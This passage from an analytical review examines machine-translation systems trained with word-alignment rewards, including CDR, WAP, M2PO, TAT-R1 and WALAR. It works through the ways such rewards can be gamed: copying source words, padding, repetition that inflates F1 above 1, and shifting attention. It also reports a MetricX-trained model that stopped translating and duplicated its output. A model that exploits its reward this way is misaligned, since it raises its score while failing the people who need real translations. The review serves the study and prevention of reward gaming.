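| Wrong meaning with the links intact | All four | Observed in a trained system by Wu and colleagues, who did not test whether training caused it |
| Changing the model's own attention | CDR | Derived from the formula only |

Another result suggests that too much weight on alignment does harm. When Liu and colleagues raised the weight on F1 from 20 to 25, spBLEU, a multilingual version of BLEU, fell from 19.7 to 16.7, and two learned metrics fell slightly. They do not describe what changed in the translations, so how the harm occurred is unclear.

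### Copying and mixing languages

When the output repeats a source word, the two words' embeddings are usually close because the words are identical. An aligner that compares embeddings therefore links them with more confidence than it would link a rare word to its translation. When a system is uncertain how to translate a word, it can get the link by leaving the word untranslated.

Liu and colleagues report that these inflated scores can lead a model to mix languages after training. They don't count how often this happened. In their preliminary experiments, a language-identification program had trouble recognising the mixed outputs, so they added a second program to detect them.

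Mixing is harder to catch than a full copy, as the example sentence shows when translated in the other direction. In the correct German translation of "The dog does not bite the man", no word links to "does". If the system writes "Der Hund does beißt den Mann nicht", coverage rises from 0.86 to 1.00 and F1 from 0.92 to 1.00. Six of the seven words in the output are still German, so it may well pass a check on the language of the whole sentence.

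A full copy of the source fails the language check, but it can score well on the other two terms in WALAR's reward. Its alignment F1 is 1.00, and Liu and colleagues found that a source sentence repeated as its own translation may also get a perfect score from quality-estimation metrics. Without the language check, adding the alignment term would not have discouraged copying.

The noun-link reward avoids this because it compares links with those of the reference. The reference links "Hund" to "dog", so a link from "Hund" to "Hund" does not increase the reward. Copying increases it only when the reference copies too, as it often does with names.

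In WAP, the aligner scores only the preference data, so the model learns to copy only if the chosen translations contain copied source text. Wu and colleagues saw this possibility and removed chosen translations that overlapped heavily with their source. Likewise, the model can learn other ways to raise its score without translating better only if ChatGPT, DeepL or a human translator has already produced a text that scores higher than its quality warrants.

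### Over-literal wording

The gloss raises its F1 score by leaving out "does", but a system can also benefit while writing grammatical English, by choosing the acceptable construction closest to the source. Coverage would then rise a little in many sentences and the text would become stiffer, but no single sentence would contain an error that a reviewer could mark. Literal wording is therefore harder to detect than copying.

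None of the studies that trained on alignment scores measured literalness. The closest evidence comes from Wu and colleagues, who trained one variant of their model only on the chosen translations. It did worse than the original model on easier sentences, and they suggest it may have overfitted to word alignment at the expense of overall quality. They did not examine whether its wording was more literal, and its worse results could have other causes, such as flaws in the machine translations it was trained on.

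### Padding and repetition

Invented words that have no links neither raise nor lower coverage, so training on coverage alone does not teach the system to leave them out. F1 and the noun-link reward both penalize the added length, as their designers intended.

Padding can raise coverage if the added words link to source words that the translation left out. For example, a system might output "The dog bites the man. Der Hund beißt den Mann nicht." The English sentence omits the negation, but the German sentence supplies a link for "nicht", so coverage is 1.00. F1 is also 1.00 because every word on both sides has a link, so a penalty for unlinked words does not lower the score for this kind of padding.

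Repetition is a special case, because Liu and colleagues count links instead of linked words. With |WA| links, m source words and n output words, their F1 simplifies to

F1 = 2|WA| / (m + n)

If each word has at most one link, the score cannot exceed 1. But the definition doesn't limit the number of links per word, and with a threshold as low as 0.001, one word can easily have several.

If the system writes "The dog does not bite the man" twice, "Hund" matches both copies of "dog" equally well, each with a proportion of about one half, far above the threshold. The output has 14 words and 12 links, so F1 is 24/20, or 1.2. Recall is 12/6, or 2, although a share of the source cannot exceed 1. Three copies raise F1 to 36/27, or 1.33. With more copies, F1 approaches 1.71, as long as the proportions stay above the threshold.

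Counting linked words instead of links would remove the reward for repetition but would not penalize it. Precision would be 12/14 and recall 6/6, so F1 would stay at 0.92, the same as for a single copy.

A good translation can also score above 1 under the printed formula. "Der Haustürschlüssel fehlt" means "The front door key is missing", and the German compound links to "front", "door" and "key". Even with no link for "is", the five links give 10/9, or 1.11. The score therefore favours translations that use several words for one. Its maximum is also much higher than that of coverage, at just under 12 for a six-word source.

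With WALAR's weight of 20, writing the example translation twice would add 5.5 points to the reward. WALAR's quality-estimation metric, MetricX, might add more. It can score a translation with or without a reference, and the input format is the same except for the added reference text. When Liu and colleagues trained a model with half a billion parameters on the quality-estimation reward alone, it learned to give its translation twice in every output. They believe the metric treated the second copy as a reference that matched the first perfectly. The larger models they trained did not do this.

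This repetition appeared without the alignment term, so it doesn't show that alignment caused the problem. But the term's published formula would reward the same behaviour. The finished WALAR system evidently did not exploit this on a large scale, because its translations averaged 65 tokens (words or pieces of words) and the human references averaged 62. The penalty for drift may have helped prevent it, or the code may count links differently from the published formula.

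### Listing alternative renderings

When a system cannot predict which word the reference uses, it can output several. Suppose the reference could have either "dog" or "hound" for "Hund". The output "The dog or hound does not bite the man" contains both and has nine words, so its noun-link reward is certain to be 2/15, or 0.133. If the system outputs only "dog" and has a 60% chance of matching the reference, its expected reward is 1.6/13, or 0.123. In this sentence, listing both words gives a higher expected reward whenever the chance of picking the right one is below 73%. The awkward wording might lower the COMET score by more than the noun-link reward rises.

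WALAR's formula needs no reference, but it also scores the output slightly higher when it lists both nouns. If both link to "Hund", the output has seven links and F1 rises from 0.92 to 0.93.

Li and colleagues use a second word reward that is easier to raise in this way. Their model writes out its reasoning before translating, and the reward is the share of the reference's noun pairs for which both words appear somewhere in the reasoning. The reward has no length term, so a model could raise it by copying the German nouns into its reasoning and listing English synonyms after each one. The list would not appear in the final translation, so it would not affect the fluency of the text that COMET judges. The only drawbacks would be the extra computation and the space the list takes up within the limit of 4,096 tokens per response.

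The reward has a weight of one tenth, so a model could gain at most 0.1 from it. In the published examples, the model discusses in its reasoning how to translate important terms, as the designers wanted. Considering two candidate translations is a normal part of that work, so there is no obvious point at which useful deliberation becomes a list written for the reward.

### Errors that leave the links intact

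"The man does not bite the dog" swaps the subject and object but gets the same scores as the correct translation in every column, because the formulas count which words have partners and don't measure how the words relate to each other. A translation can also attach an adjective to the wrong noun, or a negation to the wrong clause, and still have all its links in place.

The result for TAT-R1 depends on whether word positions must match. Li and colleagues write each link as a pair of words with their positions, and count the links that appear in both alignments. If the positions must match, the reversed sentence scores 0 because both nouns have moved, and the translation that loses the negation falls from 0.182 to 0.091 because "man" moves from seventh to fifth place. The correct translation would then rank first. But a harmless rewording that shifted a noun by one place would also lower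 the reward, which would defeat the purpose of allowing free sentence structure. The paper describes the reward as a measure of word overlap and adds a separate reward for order, so the table assumes that only the words count.

The order reward detects the reversal by comparing the order of the nouns with their order in the reference. The reversed sentence gets 0 instead of 1, which lowers the total by 0.1 because the order reward has a weight of one tenth. But the correct passive sentence "The man is not bitten by the dog" also gets 0 for order. It has one more word, so its noun-link reward is 0.143, compared with 0.154 for the reversed sentence. The alignment rewards for the answer therefore rank a false statement above a true one, and only COMET can correct the ranking.

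Mistranslated words can also keep their links. The mistranslation "The dog does not lick the man" earns the full noun-link reward because the formula ignores verbs. Coverage may not fall either, since ordinary aligners often link mistranslated words. A wrong noun does lower the noun-link reward, but a good synonym lowers it just as much.

Wu and colleagues give two examples in which their trained system covered more of the source text but still translated it inaccurately. One source text describes pictures that come in a sturdy envelope, "in the box with frame". The original model left out the pictures and the box, while the trained model included both but wrote that the frame was in the box. In the other example, the trained model included the word "pot", which the original model had left out, but wrote "This pot is worth buying" for a Chinese sentence that means "This pot is a good buy".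 They call this translation incorrect, though the two English sentences are close in meaning.

The original model's version omitted content in both examples, so the training did not clearly make either translation worse. The examples show that a rise in coverage can overstate an improvement, but they do not establish that the training taught the model to lose meaning in order to gain links.

### When the aligner is the model's own attention

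WAP, TAT-R1 and WALAR take their links from a separate aligner that training does not change, so the translation model can raise its score only by producing different text. For CDR, Kong and colleagues instead took the links from the attention weights of the model being trained, so the same parameters produce both the translation and the links used to score it. A change in those parameters could raise CDR while the translation stays the same.

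The effect can be extreme because attention also determines C_ref, the set of words that the output has to cover. If the model's attention stays on the first source word throughout, C_ref contains only that word, every output covers it, and CDR is 1 for any translation.

Attention also lets padding raise CDR, because it links every output word, even an invented one, to a source word. With hand-assigned links, invented words leave CDR unchanged. But if attention gives the invented word "sausages" its highest weight on "nicht", a translation without the negation counts as covering "nicht". Invented words can never lower CDR, because extra links only add to the set of covered words.

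These possibilities matter because a model can translate well without accurate attention. Koehn and Knowles (2017), in *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, compared attention with the links of a conventional statistical aligner in six language directions. In five of them, the source word with the most attention matched the aligner's choice for 72% to 78% of output words. From German to English, the figure was only 14.9%. In the example they show, the attention is off by one position throughout, yet the translation quality was high. They call this case an outlier and have no intuitive explanation for it, although they saw equally large divergence under other data conditions.

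A steady shift by one position has little effect on CDR, because it occurs in both the reference and the output, and most of it cancels when the formula compares the two sets. Irregular differences do not cancel. *What does Attention in Neural Machine Translation Pay Attention to?* (2017) attributes the gap between attention and alignment to models attending to context words. Koehn and Knowles point out that a model translating a verb, for example, may use the subject and object to choose the right meaning. They add that the encoder, the part of the network that reads the source, mixes information from the whole sentence into its representation of each word. The model can therefore obtain information about a word without attending to that word's position.

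In *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019) trained English-to-German models on image captions, with a penalty for attention to the source words that an aligner had linked to each output word. Without the penalty, the model gave those words 20.6% of its attention and reached a BLEU score of 24.4. A mild penalty cut the share to 7.0%, close to the 5.9% that even attention would give them, but lowered BLEU only to 23.7. A stronger penalty cut the share to 1.1% and BLEU to 20.6, still above the 14.9 of a model with no attention.

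The models moved the information in other ways. In some, the attention was off by one or two positions, and the network carried a word's content to its neighbours before attention was applied. In others, trained on artificial tasks such as reversing a sequence of symbols, all the attention went to the first position, a pattern that would give a CDR of 1 for every output. Those models still outperformed models without attention.

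The experiment shows that attention can change a lot with little loss of translation quality, but not that training on CDR would change it. Pruthi and colleagues penalised the attention weights directly, so each training step pushed them away from the aligned words. The algorithm that Kong and colleagues used treats CDR as a fixed number for each sampled translation and makes high-scoring translations more probable, so the update does not push attention towards a pattern that would raise the score. Attention could still drift because it shares parameters with the rest of the model, but any resulting rise in CDR would be a side effect. A developer who kept whichever saved version of the model had the highest CDR would create more direct pressure, because that choice favours attention patterns that raise the score as much as it favours fuller translation.

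Two features of Kong and colleagues' training method reduce the risk but don't remove it. In the smoothed version, the network that predicts CDR reads only the source and the translation, so the attention weights cannot affect its predictions directly. But it learns from CDR values computed from the model's attention, and it keeps learning as the model changes. The batches in which the model learns to imitate human translations discourage copying, padding and broken grammar. They protect less against altered attention, because a model could move most of its attention off the aligned words and lose 0.7 BLEU. Taking the links from a frozen copy of the starting model would entirely prevent the system from raising its score by altering its attention.

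The shared parameters also complicate comparisons between systems. If each system's CDR is computed from its own attention, a higher value after training may reflect a fuller translation, a different attention pattern or both. Human ratings or links from an aligner not used in training can separate the two explanations.

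## What happened when systems were trained on alignment scores?

Kong and colleagues collected human ratings as well as CDR values, so their results show whether a higher CDR went with fuller translations. In their main tests, in 2018, they translated Chinese into English with a recurrent neural network, an older design than the Transformer that current systems use. They trained a baseline on 1.25 million translated sentence pairs, then continued training from it with different rewards.

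One comparison system used adversarial training instead of an alignment reward. In adversarial training, a second network learns to tell human translations from machine translations, and the translation model is rewarded when that network mistakes its output for a human translation.

| Training | BLEU | CDR | Human adequacy rating (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 36.76 | 0.68 | 3.31 |
| Adversarial reward, no CDR | 37.59 | 0.71 | 3.57 |
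| CDR as the reward | 38.02 | 0.75 | 3.69 |
| Reward from a network that predicts CDR | 38.42 | 0.80 | 3.79 |

The BLEU scores cover four standard test sets, and the other two columns cover 100 sentences. The ratings rise with CDR from row to row. A change in the model's attention could raise CDR without improving the translations, but two human readers also found the translations more complete, so at least part of the improvement is real.

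It is less clear how much of the gain comes from CDR. The adversarial system, which did not use alignment, had already gained 0.26 of the 0.38 rating points gained with the CDR reward. If the spreads printed beside the ratings are standard deviations across sentences, the remaining 0.12 is about 1.5 standard errors, which could easily be chance.

BLEU gives a better comparison because the test sets are larger and Kong and colleagues tried several rewards in the same procedure. The system reached a BLEU score of 37.44 when trained on BLEU itself, 37.75 when trained on chrF3, which measures overlap in characters, and 38.02 when trained on CDR. The CDR reward did not include BLEU, so the higher BLEU score is good evidence that the model learned something useful from CDR.

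The table may also show regressional Goodhart. For each 0.01 gain in CDR, the human rating rose by 0.09 in the adversarial system, 0.05 in the system rewarded with CDR and 0.04 in the system rewarded with predicted CDR. This pattern is expected if part of the gain on a score used in training is noise, but shifts in attention could also produce it. The evidence is weak because there are so few systems and the CDR values are rounded to two decimals.

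Stronger models gained less. On English-to-German translation with a Transformer, the CDR reward raised BLEU from 27.30 to 27.80 in the smaller model and from 28.35 to 28.63 in the larger one, and Kong and colleagues mark neither gain as statistically significant. The version with predicted CDR reached 28.01 and 28.99, and both gains were significant. A stronger model probably leaves out less, so the reward has less to correct.

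The paper's example of a successful correction is a Chinese sentence in which the chairman of AOL Time Warner announces his resignation and says it is best for the company. The baseline dropped the second half of the sentence, while the trained system included it, and CDR rose from 0.56 to 0.88. Both translations leave out the chairman's name, Case, which is in the source. A reader would consider that a serious omission, but the name is only one of many words in the CDR calculation.

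### WAP: preferring the translation with higher coverage

Wu and colleagues worked with a much more capable system, ALMA-13B, a 13-billion-parameter translation model built on the language model Llama. Their method, WAP, scores three existing translations of each source text for coverage, then uses DPO to train the model towards the highest-scoring translation and away from the lowest.

Coverage is a noisy guide to which of two translations is better, and WAP's filters on the training pairs remove some of the noise. One filter drops pairs with nearly identical meanings, defined as a sentence-embedding similarity above 0.9. This should remove many pairs whose coverage differs only because the aligner linked an article in one translation and missed it in the other. Another filter, against copying, drops pairs in which the chosen translation has a BLEU score above 20 when compared with the source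 text.

A published example shows that the scores can be inaccurate and still rank a pair correctly. The English source describes a one-bedroom property with a convoluted layout, whose owner, Joanne, wanted storage space and a mezzanine. DeepL's Chinese translation left out everything before Joanne's name, which was 21 of the 39 source words. The aligner still gave it a coverage score of 70, although at most 46% of the source words had a counterpart in the translation. ChatGPT's complete translation scored 84, so it became the preferred translation for DPO, which uses only the ranking.

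For the human evaluation, Wu and colleagues selected the 100 Chinese-to-English test items on which the untrained ALMA had the lowest COMET scores. Three volunteers judged both systems' translations without knowing which was which. They preferred WAP's translation in 39.66% of cases and ALMA's in 11.33%, and preferred neither in the rest.

| Judged free of | ALMA-13B | After WAP |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | 56% | 80% |
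| Hallucination | 64% | 76% |

Complete omissions and complete hallucinations, which each made up about 4% of cases before training, disappeared. In one published English-to-Chinese example, the untrained model repeated the word for "fastening" over and over. The trained model translated only part of the same text.

The results for the whole test set are mixed. Wu and colleagues report an average COMET score of 76.83 for ALMA, which cannot be right because it is lower than all ten scores being averaged. The averages below are therefore recomputed from the scores for each translation direction, into and out of English for Chinese, Czech, German, Icelandic and Russian.

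| Average score | ALMA-13B | After WAP |
|---|---|---|
| COMET, into English | 84.36 | 84.55 |
| COMET, out of English | 86.80 | 85.97 |
| COMET, all ten directions | 85.58 | 85.26 |
| BLEU, into English | 35.28 | 36.08 |
| BLEU, out of English | 31.39 | 30.79 |
| BLEU, all ten directions | 33.34 | 33.44 |

The overall averages don't show that results differed by translation direction. COMET rose in all five directions into English, by 0.08 to 0.35 points, and fell in all five directions out of English, by 0.57 to 1.47 points. BLEU also fell in every direction out of English.

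With WAP, COMET scores drop by at least 0.5 points in every translation direction out of English. Wu and colleagues argue that WAP does not lower general performance by 0.25 points or more because a significance test found no significant drop of that size, but such a test can miss a real drop.

The largest fall was in translation into Icelandic. Wu and colleagues suggest that the aligner and Google Translate are less reliable for a language with little training data. This may be true, but it does not explain the losses in German, Czech, Chinese and Russian. Some of the loss may come from DPO itself. *Beyond Single-Reward* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports that a smaller ALMA model's COMET scores in German, Czech and Icelandic were about a quarter of a point lower after conventional DPO than before it.

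Over-literal wording would also lower COMET scores, but nobody rated the translations out of English, so there is no direct evidence of whether they were too literal. The earlier examples about the picture frame and the pot are the clearest sign that WAP can improve coverage without improving quality. In both, the trained system covered more of the source but got the meaning wrong. Wu and colleagues also conclude that quality does not necessarily improve with coverage.

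### How much of WAP's improvement is real?

Most of the evidence for WAP comes from the items on which the untrained model had scored worst. On these "hard" items, 100 per direction, COMET rose in all ten directions, by 4.0 points on average. On the remaining items, it fell in all ten, by 0.6.

Choosing test items this way favours any new system, because of regression to the mean. A translation can score badly because the sentence is difficult or because the model happened to fail on it, for instance by getting stuck on one word. A second system faces the same difficult sentences but will not necessarily fail in the same places. Even if the two systems are equally good overall, the second will therefore do better on those items on average, and slightly worse on the rest, where chance favoured the first.

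On the hard items, ALMA scored 23.0 COMET points below its overall average, and WAP scored 18.7 points below its own. If the two systems' scores have the same spread and a linear relationship across sentences, a correlation of 0.81 between them would be enough to produce WAP's smaller drop without any special improvement on hard sentences. Wu and colleagues do not report the correlation, so readers cannot tell from the hard items how much of the gain is real.

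They point out that the average COMET gain shrinks as the hard set grows, from 4.0 points with 100 items to 2.5 with 200 and 0.8 with 500. They take this as further evidence that WAP helps with difficult sentences in particular. Regression to the mean would produce the same decline, because extreme failures make up a smaller share of a larger set. Selecting the hard items by a third system's scores would have avoided the problem.

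In their second evaluation, they asked GPT-4 for a coverage percentage for each translation. The average on the same hard items rose from 88.3 to 93.3. This result has the same selection problem, and it also measures coverage, the property that WAP trained for. GPT-4 doesn't use word links, so the gain is less likely to come from errors specific to the aligner. But a stiff, literal translation can contain everything in the source, so a coverage percentage would not reveal a loss of fluency.

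The human evaluation is better evidence, although it also used hard items. Raters didn't know which system produced each translation, but this doesn't correct for a biased choice of sentences. The evaluation also covered only Chinese to English, the direction in which WAP gained most on the hard items (9.1 points on COMET and 17.2 on GPT-4's coverage score), so raters would probably have shown a smaller preference for WAP in the other nine directions.

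Still, the pattern of errors suggests that some of the improvement is real. The share of judgements with an omission fell by more than half, from 44% to 20%, while the share with a hallucination fell by a third, from 36% to 24%. Regression to the mean should reduce both kinds of error, but it doesn't obviously explain why omissions fell further. Training on coverage would explain the difference, because the score counts source words. WAP probably reduces omissions in Chinese-to-English translation, but by less than the published figures suggest.

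It is also unclear whether coverage caused the improvement. Most of the chosen translations came from ChatGPT and many of the rejected ones from human translators, so WAP may have partly trained ALMA to write like ChatGPT.

Wu and colleagues ran an ablation, an experiment that removes one part of a method. They fine-tuned one copy of ALMA on the chosen translations and another on the rejected ones, without DPO. The first copy had clearly higher BLEU scores on both hard and easy items. Regression to the mean helps both copies on the hard items, so this comparison is fairer than the one with untrained ALMA. It shows that the chosen translations were better training material, but not whether an aligner was needed to find them, since a rule that always preferred ChatGPT would have made many of the same choices. Wu and colleagues did not test such a rule.

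The copy trained on the chosen translations was well behind both ALMA and WAP on the easy items, which are the great majority, but it was competitive on the hard ones. Since it is generally the weaker system, the hard set probably favours new systems.

### M2PO: coverage combined with quality estimation

Wang and colleagues regard methods like WAP as effective but say these methods often treat hallucination as an isolated problem. Their method, M2PO, combines a measure of faithfulness with a quality-estimation metric called KIWI-XXL. In an early version, they generated 16 translations of each source and scored each one with KIWI-XXL and with WSPAlign, the aligner that WAP uses. They then added the two scores, each on a scale from 0 to 100, with equal weight. They also used the aligner to find fluent translations with high KIWI-XXL scores but low alignment scores, which served as instructive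 bad examples.

With this reward, COMET scores rose by 0.95 points from English to German and by 1.35 from English to Czech, both directions in which WAP had lowered them. The starting model was a smaller ALMA with 7 billion parameters. The result shows that an alignment score can be part of a reward that improves general quality. It doesn't show that the alignment score caused the improvement, because the ablations for this version remove several components but never the alignment term on its own. M2PO also trains the model to imitate the best candidate directly, and without this the score on XCOMET, another learned metric, fell by more than five points.

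In a later version, Wang and colleagues replaced the aligner with a language model, GPT-4o-mini, which gives each translation one of four faithfulness grades. They explain the change with a test on HalOmi that also provides the WSPAlign correlations Wu and colleagues had not reported.

| Score | Correlation with hallucination labels | Correlation with omission labels |
|---|---|---|
| WSPAlign | 0.62 | 0.64 |
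| KIWI-XXL | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| GPT-4o-mini grades | 0.74 | 0.71 |

The aligner does worse than the language model on both kinds of error, but better than the quality-estimation metric on omissions. This supports using the aligner alongside such a metric when a language model would be too expensive.

M2PO also uses coverage as a test. Wang and colleagues give Gemini 2.0 Flash, a language model from Google, the same question that Wu and colleagues gave GPT-4. They chose a different model from the one that supplies the training grades, to reduce the risk that the system scores well because it has learned its judge's biases.

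In one experiment, Wang and colleagues varied the penalty for partial errors. The normal scale gives 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1 for the four grades, while a strict scale gives 1 for full faithfulness and 0 for everything else. Of the four scales they tried, the strict one produced the highest coverage, but the gain over the normal scale was negligible (97.90 compared with 97.87). It also produced the lowest XCOMET score, a noticeable loss in general quality (89.02 compared with 89.67). They attribute this result to the strict scale discarding useful information about partly correct translations.

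### TAT-R1: rewarding the translation of nouns

Li and colleagues built TAT-R1 by training a general-purpose language model with 7 billion parameters on about 16,000 Chinese–English sentence pairs. They used COMET as a reward, plus three rewards based on noun links. These three reward the model for using the right words, putting them in the right order, and including them in its reasoning. They also trained comparison systems on COMET alone and on COMET plus BLEU.

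The terminology test consists of 500 English–German sentence pairs, although the training data contained no German. Terminology accuracy is the share of source terms whose expected translation appears in the output. The other rows come from ordinary competition test sets for translating news between Chinese and English. COMETKiwi is a quality-estimation metric from the same family as KIWI-XXL.

| Measure | COMET only | COMET + BLEU | TAT-R1 |
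|---|---|---|---|
| Terminology accuracy, English–German | 54.42 | 54.91 | 56.42 |
| BLEU, Chinese–English | 22.32 | 25.08 | 24.40 |
| BLEU, English–Chinese | 36.12 | 40.98 | 39.45 |
| COMETKiwi, Chinese–English | 77.51 | 75.83 | 77.20 |
| COMETKiwi, English–Chinese | 75.79 | 71.33 | 75.57 |
| XCOMET, Chinese–English | 88.59 | 87.62 | 88.38 |
| XCOMET, English–Chinese | 79.42 | 77.08 | 78.65 |

Terminology accuracy rose by 2.0 points over COMET alone. It also rose each time Li and colleagues added one of the three rewards, from 54.42 to 55.57, 55.73 and 56.42. These increases are small and have no error margins, but the gain carried over to a language that the reward had never scored, so a quirk of the Chinese–English aligner is an unlikely explanation. BLEU, COMETKiwi and XCOMET also rose on the German test.

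Between Chinese and English, BLEU rose and both learned metrics fell slightly. The rise in BLEU is weak evidence of better translation, because BLEU counts matches with the reference and the noun-link reward already encourages the system to use the same nouns as the reference. Li and colleagues measure general quality by averaging BLEU with the two learned metrics, and TAT-R1 scores higher on that average than the system trained only on COMET. Without BLEU, TAT-R1 scores slightly lower in both directions. The differences are small enough to fit their description of general performance as comparable.

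Rewarding BLEU directly did much more damage. It lowered COMETKiwi by 4.5 points in English-to-Chinese translation, and Li and colleagues saw an obvious loss of fluency in individual translations. They attribute the difference to how much of the text each reward controls. BLEU rewards matching word sequences throughout the sentence, while the noun-link reward does not constrain sentence structure. However, adding only the reward for the right nouns to COMET lowered COMETKiwi by 2.3 points, also in English-to-Chinese translation. The score recovered only when all three alignment rewards were used, and Li and colleagues do not explain either result.

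They report no training run without the length term, which is meant to stop the model from padding its translations to raise the noun-link reward, so it is unknown whether the model would have done this without the term. They also did not have people judge the results, so they would have missed any change in wording that learned metrics overlook.

### Did stronger optimisation lead to gaming?

These methods optimize the alignment score to very different degrees. WAP chooses among three translations that competent translators or established systems have already written. If the three were random drafts from one system, the one with the highest coverage would score on average 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 1.77 for the best of 16. The corresponding KL divergences are 0.43 and 1.84. A translation that scores well only because of a flaw in the aligner can't enter the training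 data unless one of the three sources happened to produce it.

TAT-R1 trained for roughly 380 batches, a similar number to WAP's 310. But the model wrote 16 new translations of every source in each of three passes through the data, about 774,000 in all, and the algorithm scored each one. If a translation scored higher because of a flaw in the reward, training made similar outputs more likely, so the next round would contain more of them. Kong and colleagues' system also learned from its own outputs, but it drew only one translation per source, and half of its batches trained it towards human translations.

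A model can change a lot even when its training data are only weakly selected. Wu and colleagues set β, which controls how strongly DPO counts a change in probability, to 0.1. At this value, the loss on a pair drops from 0.69 to 0.1 only when the model has shifted the odds in favor of the chosen translation by a factor of about six billion, or about 1.5 per token if both translations are 30 tokens long. DPO can therefore keep changing the model even after the model clearly prefers the better translation, and the probability taken from the rejected one may go to outputs that nobody scored. Wu and colleagues limited this by training for only one pass, but they do not report how much the model changed.

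The only direct comparison of the two approaches comes from the later version of M2PO. Wang and colleagues used the same combined reward for M2PO, which scores its candidates before training, and for two online methods, GRPO and its close relative GSPO. GRPO reached 97.55 on Gemini's coverage score and 89.15 on XCOMET, compared with 97.76 and 89.28 for GSPO and 97.87 and 89.67 for M2PO. All three improved on the starting model on both measures, so online training did not cause a collapse here. However, the faithfulness grades came from a language model, which has different weaknesses from an aligner.

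None of these studies shows outright gaming, where a system learns to raise its word-alignment score at the expense of the translation. The closest case comes from preliminary work on WALAR, in which Liu and colleagues found that copied source words could lead to mixed-language output. WAP's losses in translation out of English could come from gaming, but also from poor training texts or side effects of DPO. The small declines in TAT-R1 could result from favouring the reference's nouns over equally good synonyms.

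The studies were also not designed to detect gaming. Human raters saw 100 sentences from Kong and colleagues' systems and 100 from WAP, all translated from Chinese into English, and none from TAT-R1. Overoptimisation would be easiest to see in a curve of held-out scores as training continues. Wang and colleagues came closest to this when they trained M2PO on increasing shares of its data. A quarter of the data gave more than half of the total gain in both coverage and XCOMET, and both scores kept rising, though more slowly, up to the full amount. Similar curves for WAP would help to show whether its losses when translating out of English came from training for too long or from the preference pairs themselves.

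## Can an alignment score stop another metric from being gamed?

WALAR uses word alignment to guard against gaming of another metric. Liu and colleagues wanted to improve translation for languages with few human translations to learn from, so their reward could use only the source text and the model's output. They built it on MetricX, a quality-estimation metric from Google that predicts how many penalty points a professional annotator would give a translation. Scores run from −25 to 0. On the annotators' scale, a minor error adds 1 penalty point and a major error adds 5. When they trained a model on MetricX alone, it almost stopped translating.

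### Training on MetricX alone

The model was LLaMAX, an open translation model with 8 billion parameters that covers about a hundred languages. Training raised the share of its outputs in the wrong language from 7.67% to 92.43%. Some outputs repeated the source sentence, some paraphrased it in the same language, and others translated it into the wrong target language.

In the published examples, MetricX penalised output in the wrong language only slightly. For a French sentence to be translated into German, a German translation with an added clause scored −0.29, an Italian translation −0.35 and a French paraphrase −0.37. For an English sentence to be translated into Chinese, an English paraphrase scored −0.66, while a Chinese translation with invented details scored −3.70. A model that translates poorly into a language can therefore score higher by rewording the source than by attempting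 the translation.

MetricX's developers had tried to fix its known weaknesses by adding artificial bad translations to its training data (Juraska, Deutsch and colleagues, 2024, *MetricX-24*). These included empty outputs, random words, fluent but unrelated sentences and translations with the end cut off. All except the empty outputs were in the target language, so they did not train the metric to penalise output in the wrong language.

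The smallest model gave every translation twice, which may have worked because MetricX treated the second copy as a reference. This is plausible because Juraska and colleagues included translations identical to the reference in the metric's training data and labelled them perfect. When they tested duplication with a human reference supplied, their main metric ranked the duplicated translation below the original in more than 99% of pairs.

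However, those duplicates had only a space between the two copies. In Liu and colleagues' example, the model wrote a line meaning "Chinese translation:" between the copies, and the output scored −2.91. The extra line may have made the second copy look more like a separate field of the metric's input, but nobody has tested this.

### What the combined reward adds

WALAR's reward is:

r = −25, if the output is in the wrong language

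r = MetricX + 20 × F1, otherwise

F1 is the alignment score that falls when words in either the source or the translation have no link. If each has 20 words, an extra link adds 0.05 to F1 and therefore 1 point to the reward, as much as avoiding a minor error does.

An alignment score could not by itself have stopped the system from producing output in the wrong language, because a good Italian translation earns about as many links as a good German one, and a copy of the source can earn even more. Liu and colleagues therefore added a language-identification program and gave outputs in the wrong language a fixed score of −25, the lowest that an output in the right language could receive.

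The fixed score has a strong effect within a group of eight outputs. If seven have rewards of about 10 and the eighth is in the wrong language, GRPO gives the seven advantages of about +0.4 and the eighth −2.6. A one-point difference in quality among the seven changes their advantages by less than 0.1. That group therefore strongly discourages output in the wrong language but provides little information about which of the other translations is best.

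Single copied words can pass this check, so a second program masks passages in another language before the aligner scores the output. In "Der Hund does beißt den Mann nicht", masking "does" lowers F1 from 1.00 back to 0.92, provided the program detects the word and excludes it from the length. Copying then no longer raises the alignment score, but it doesn't lower it either. Any penalty has to come from MetricX, which still scores the unmasked output.

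Liu and colleagues trained on 254,000 sentences across 1,016 language directions, with eight outputs per sentence. According to the project's code page, LeiLiLab's *WALAR*, training made one pass through the data, for a total of about two million scored outputs, more than twice as many as for TAT-R1. The training reward needed no human translations, but they used such translations to choose the directions, keeping those in which the starting model had an spBLEU score between 1 and 20. Training without this filter lowered the final spBLEU by only about 0.3.

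### What each part contributed

The table compares versions of the same model trained with different parts of the reward. The spBLEU and xCOMET scores are averages over translation into and out of seven languages. Outputs in the wrong language receive an xCOMET score of 0.

| Reward | Wrong language | Mean length (tokens) | spBLEU | xCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 7.67% | 83.0 | 17.3 | 67.6 |
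| MetricX | 92.43% | 40.0 | 2.4 | 0.1 |
| MetricX and language check | 3.96% | 79.1 | 13.0 | 71.9 |
| WALAR (all parts) | 4.44% | 65.2 | 19.5 | 71.3 |
| Human references | 0% | 62.0 | | |

The language check alone reversed most of the collapse. Adding alignment and masking together then raised spBLEU by 6.4 points and lowered xCOMET by 0.6. Liu and colleagues write that WALAR did best on both metrics, but in their figures the version without alignment scored slightly higher on xCOMET, both into and out of the seven languages. They also give two xCOMET values for the starting model, 67.6 in this comparison and 65.0 in their main results. The evidence for alignment therefore comes from spBLEU and length.

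They take the output lengths as confirmation that alignment prevents both omissions and additions. The evidence is better for additions, since the mean length fell from 79 tokens to 65, close to the references. The 40 tokens under MetricX alone are weak evidence of omissions, because most of those outputs were in the wrong language. Token counts for the same content vary widely between languages, so a complete English sentence could have far fewer tokens than its translation.

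The starting model also wrote the longest outputs, so training on MetricX with the language check did not create the excess length. The training failed to remove that excess, although MetricX slightly favors shorter translations. In *Penalizing Length*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) gave MetricX pairs of equally good translations from English, and it scored the shorter one higher 56% of the time.

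Liu and colleagues attribute the low spBLEU of the version without alignment to additions. Additions can't be the whole explanation, because the starting model wrote even more and scored 17.3. Freer wording could also have lowered spBLEU, since a good paraphrase shares fewer words with the reference.

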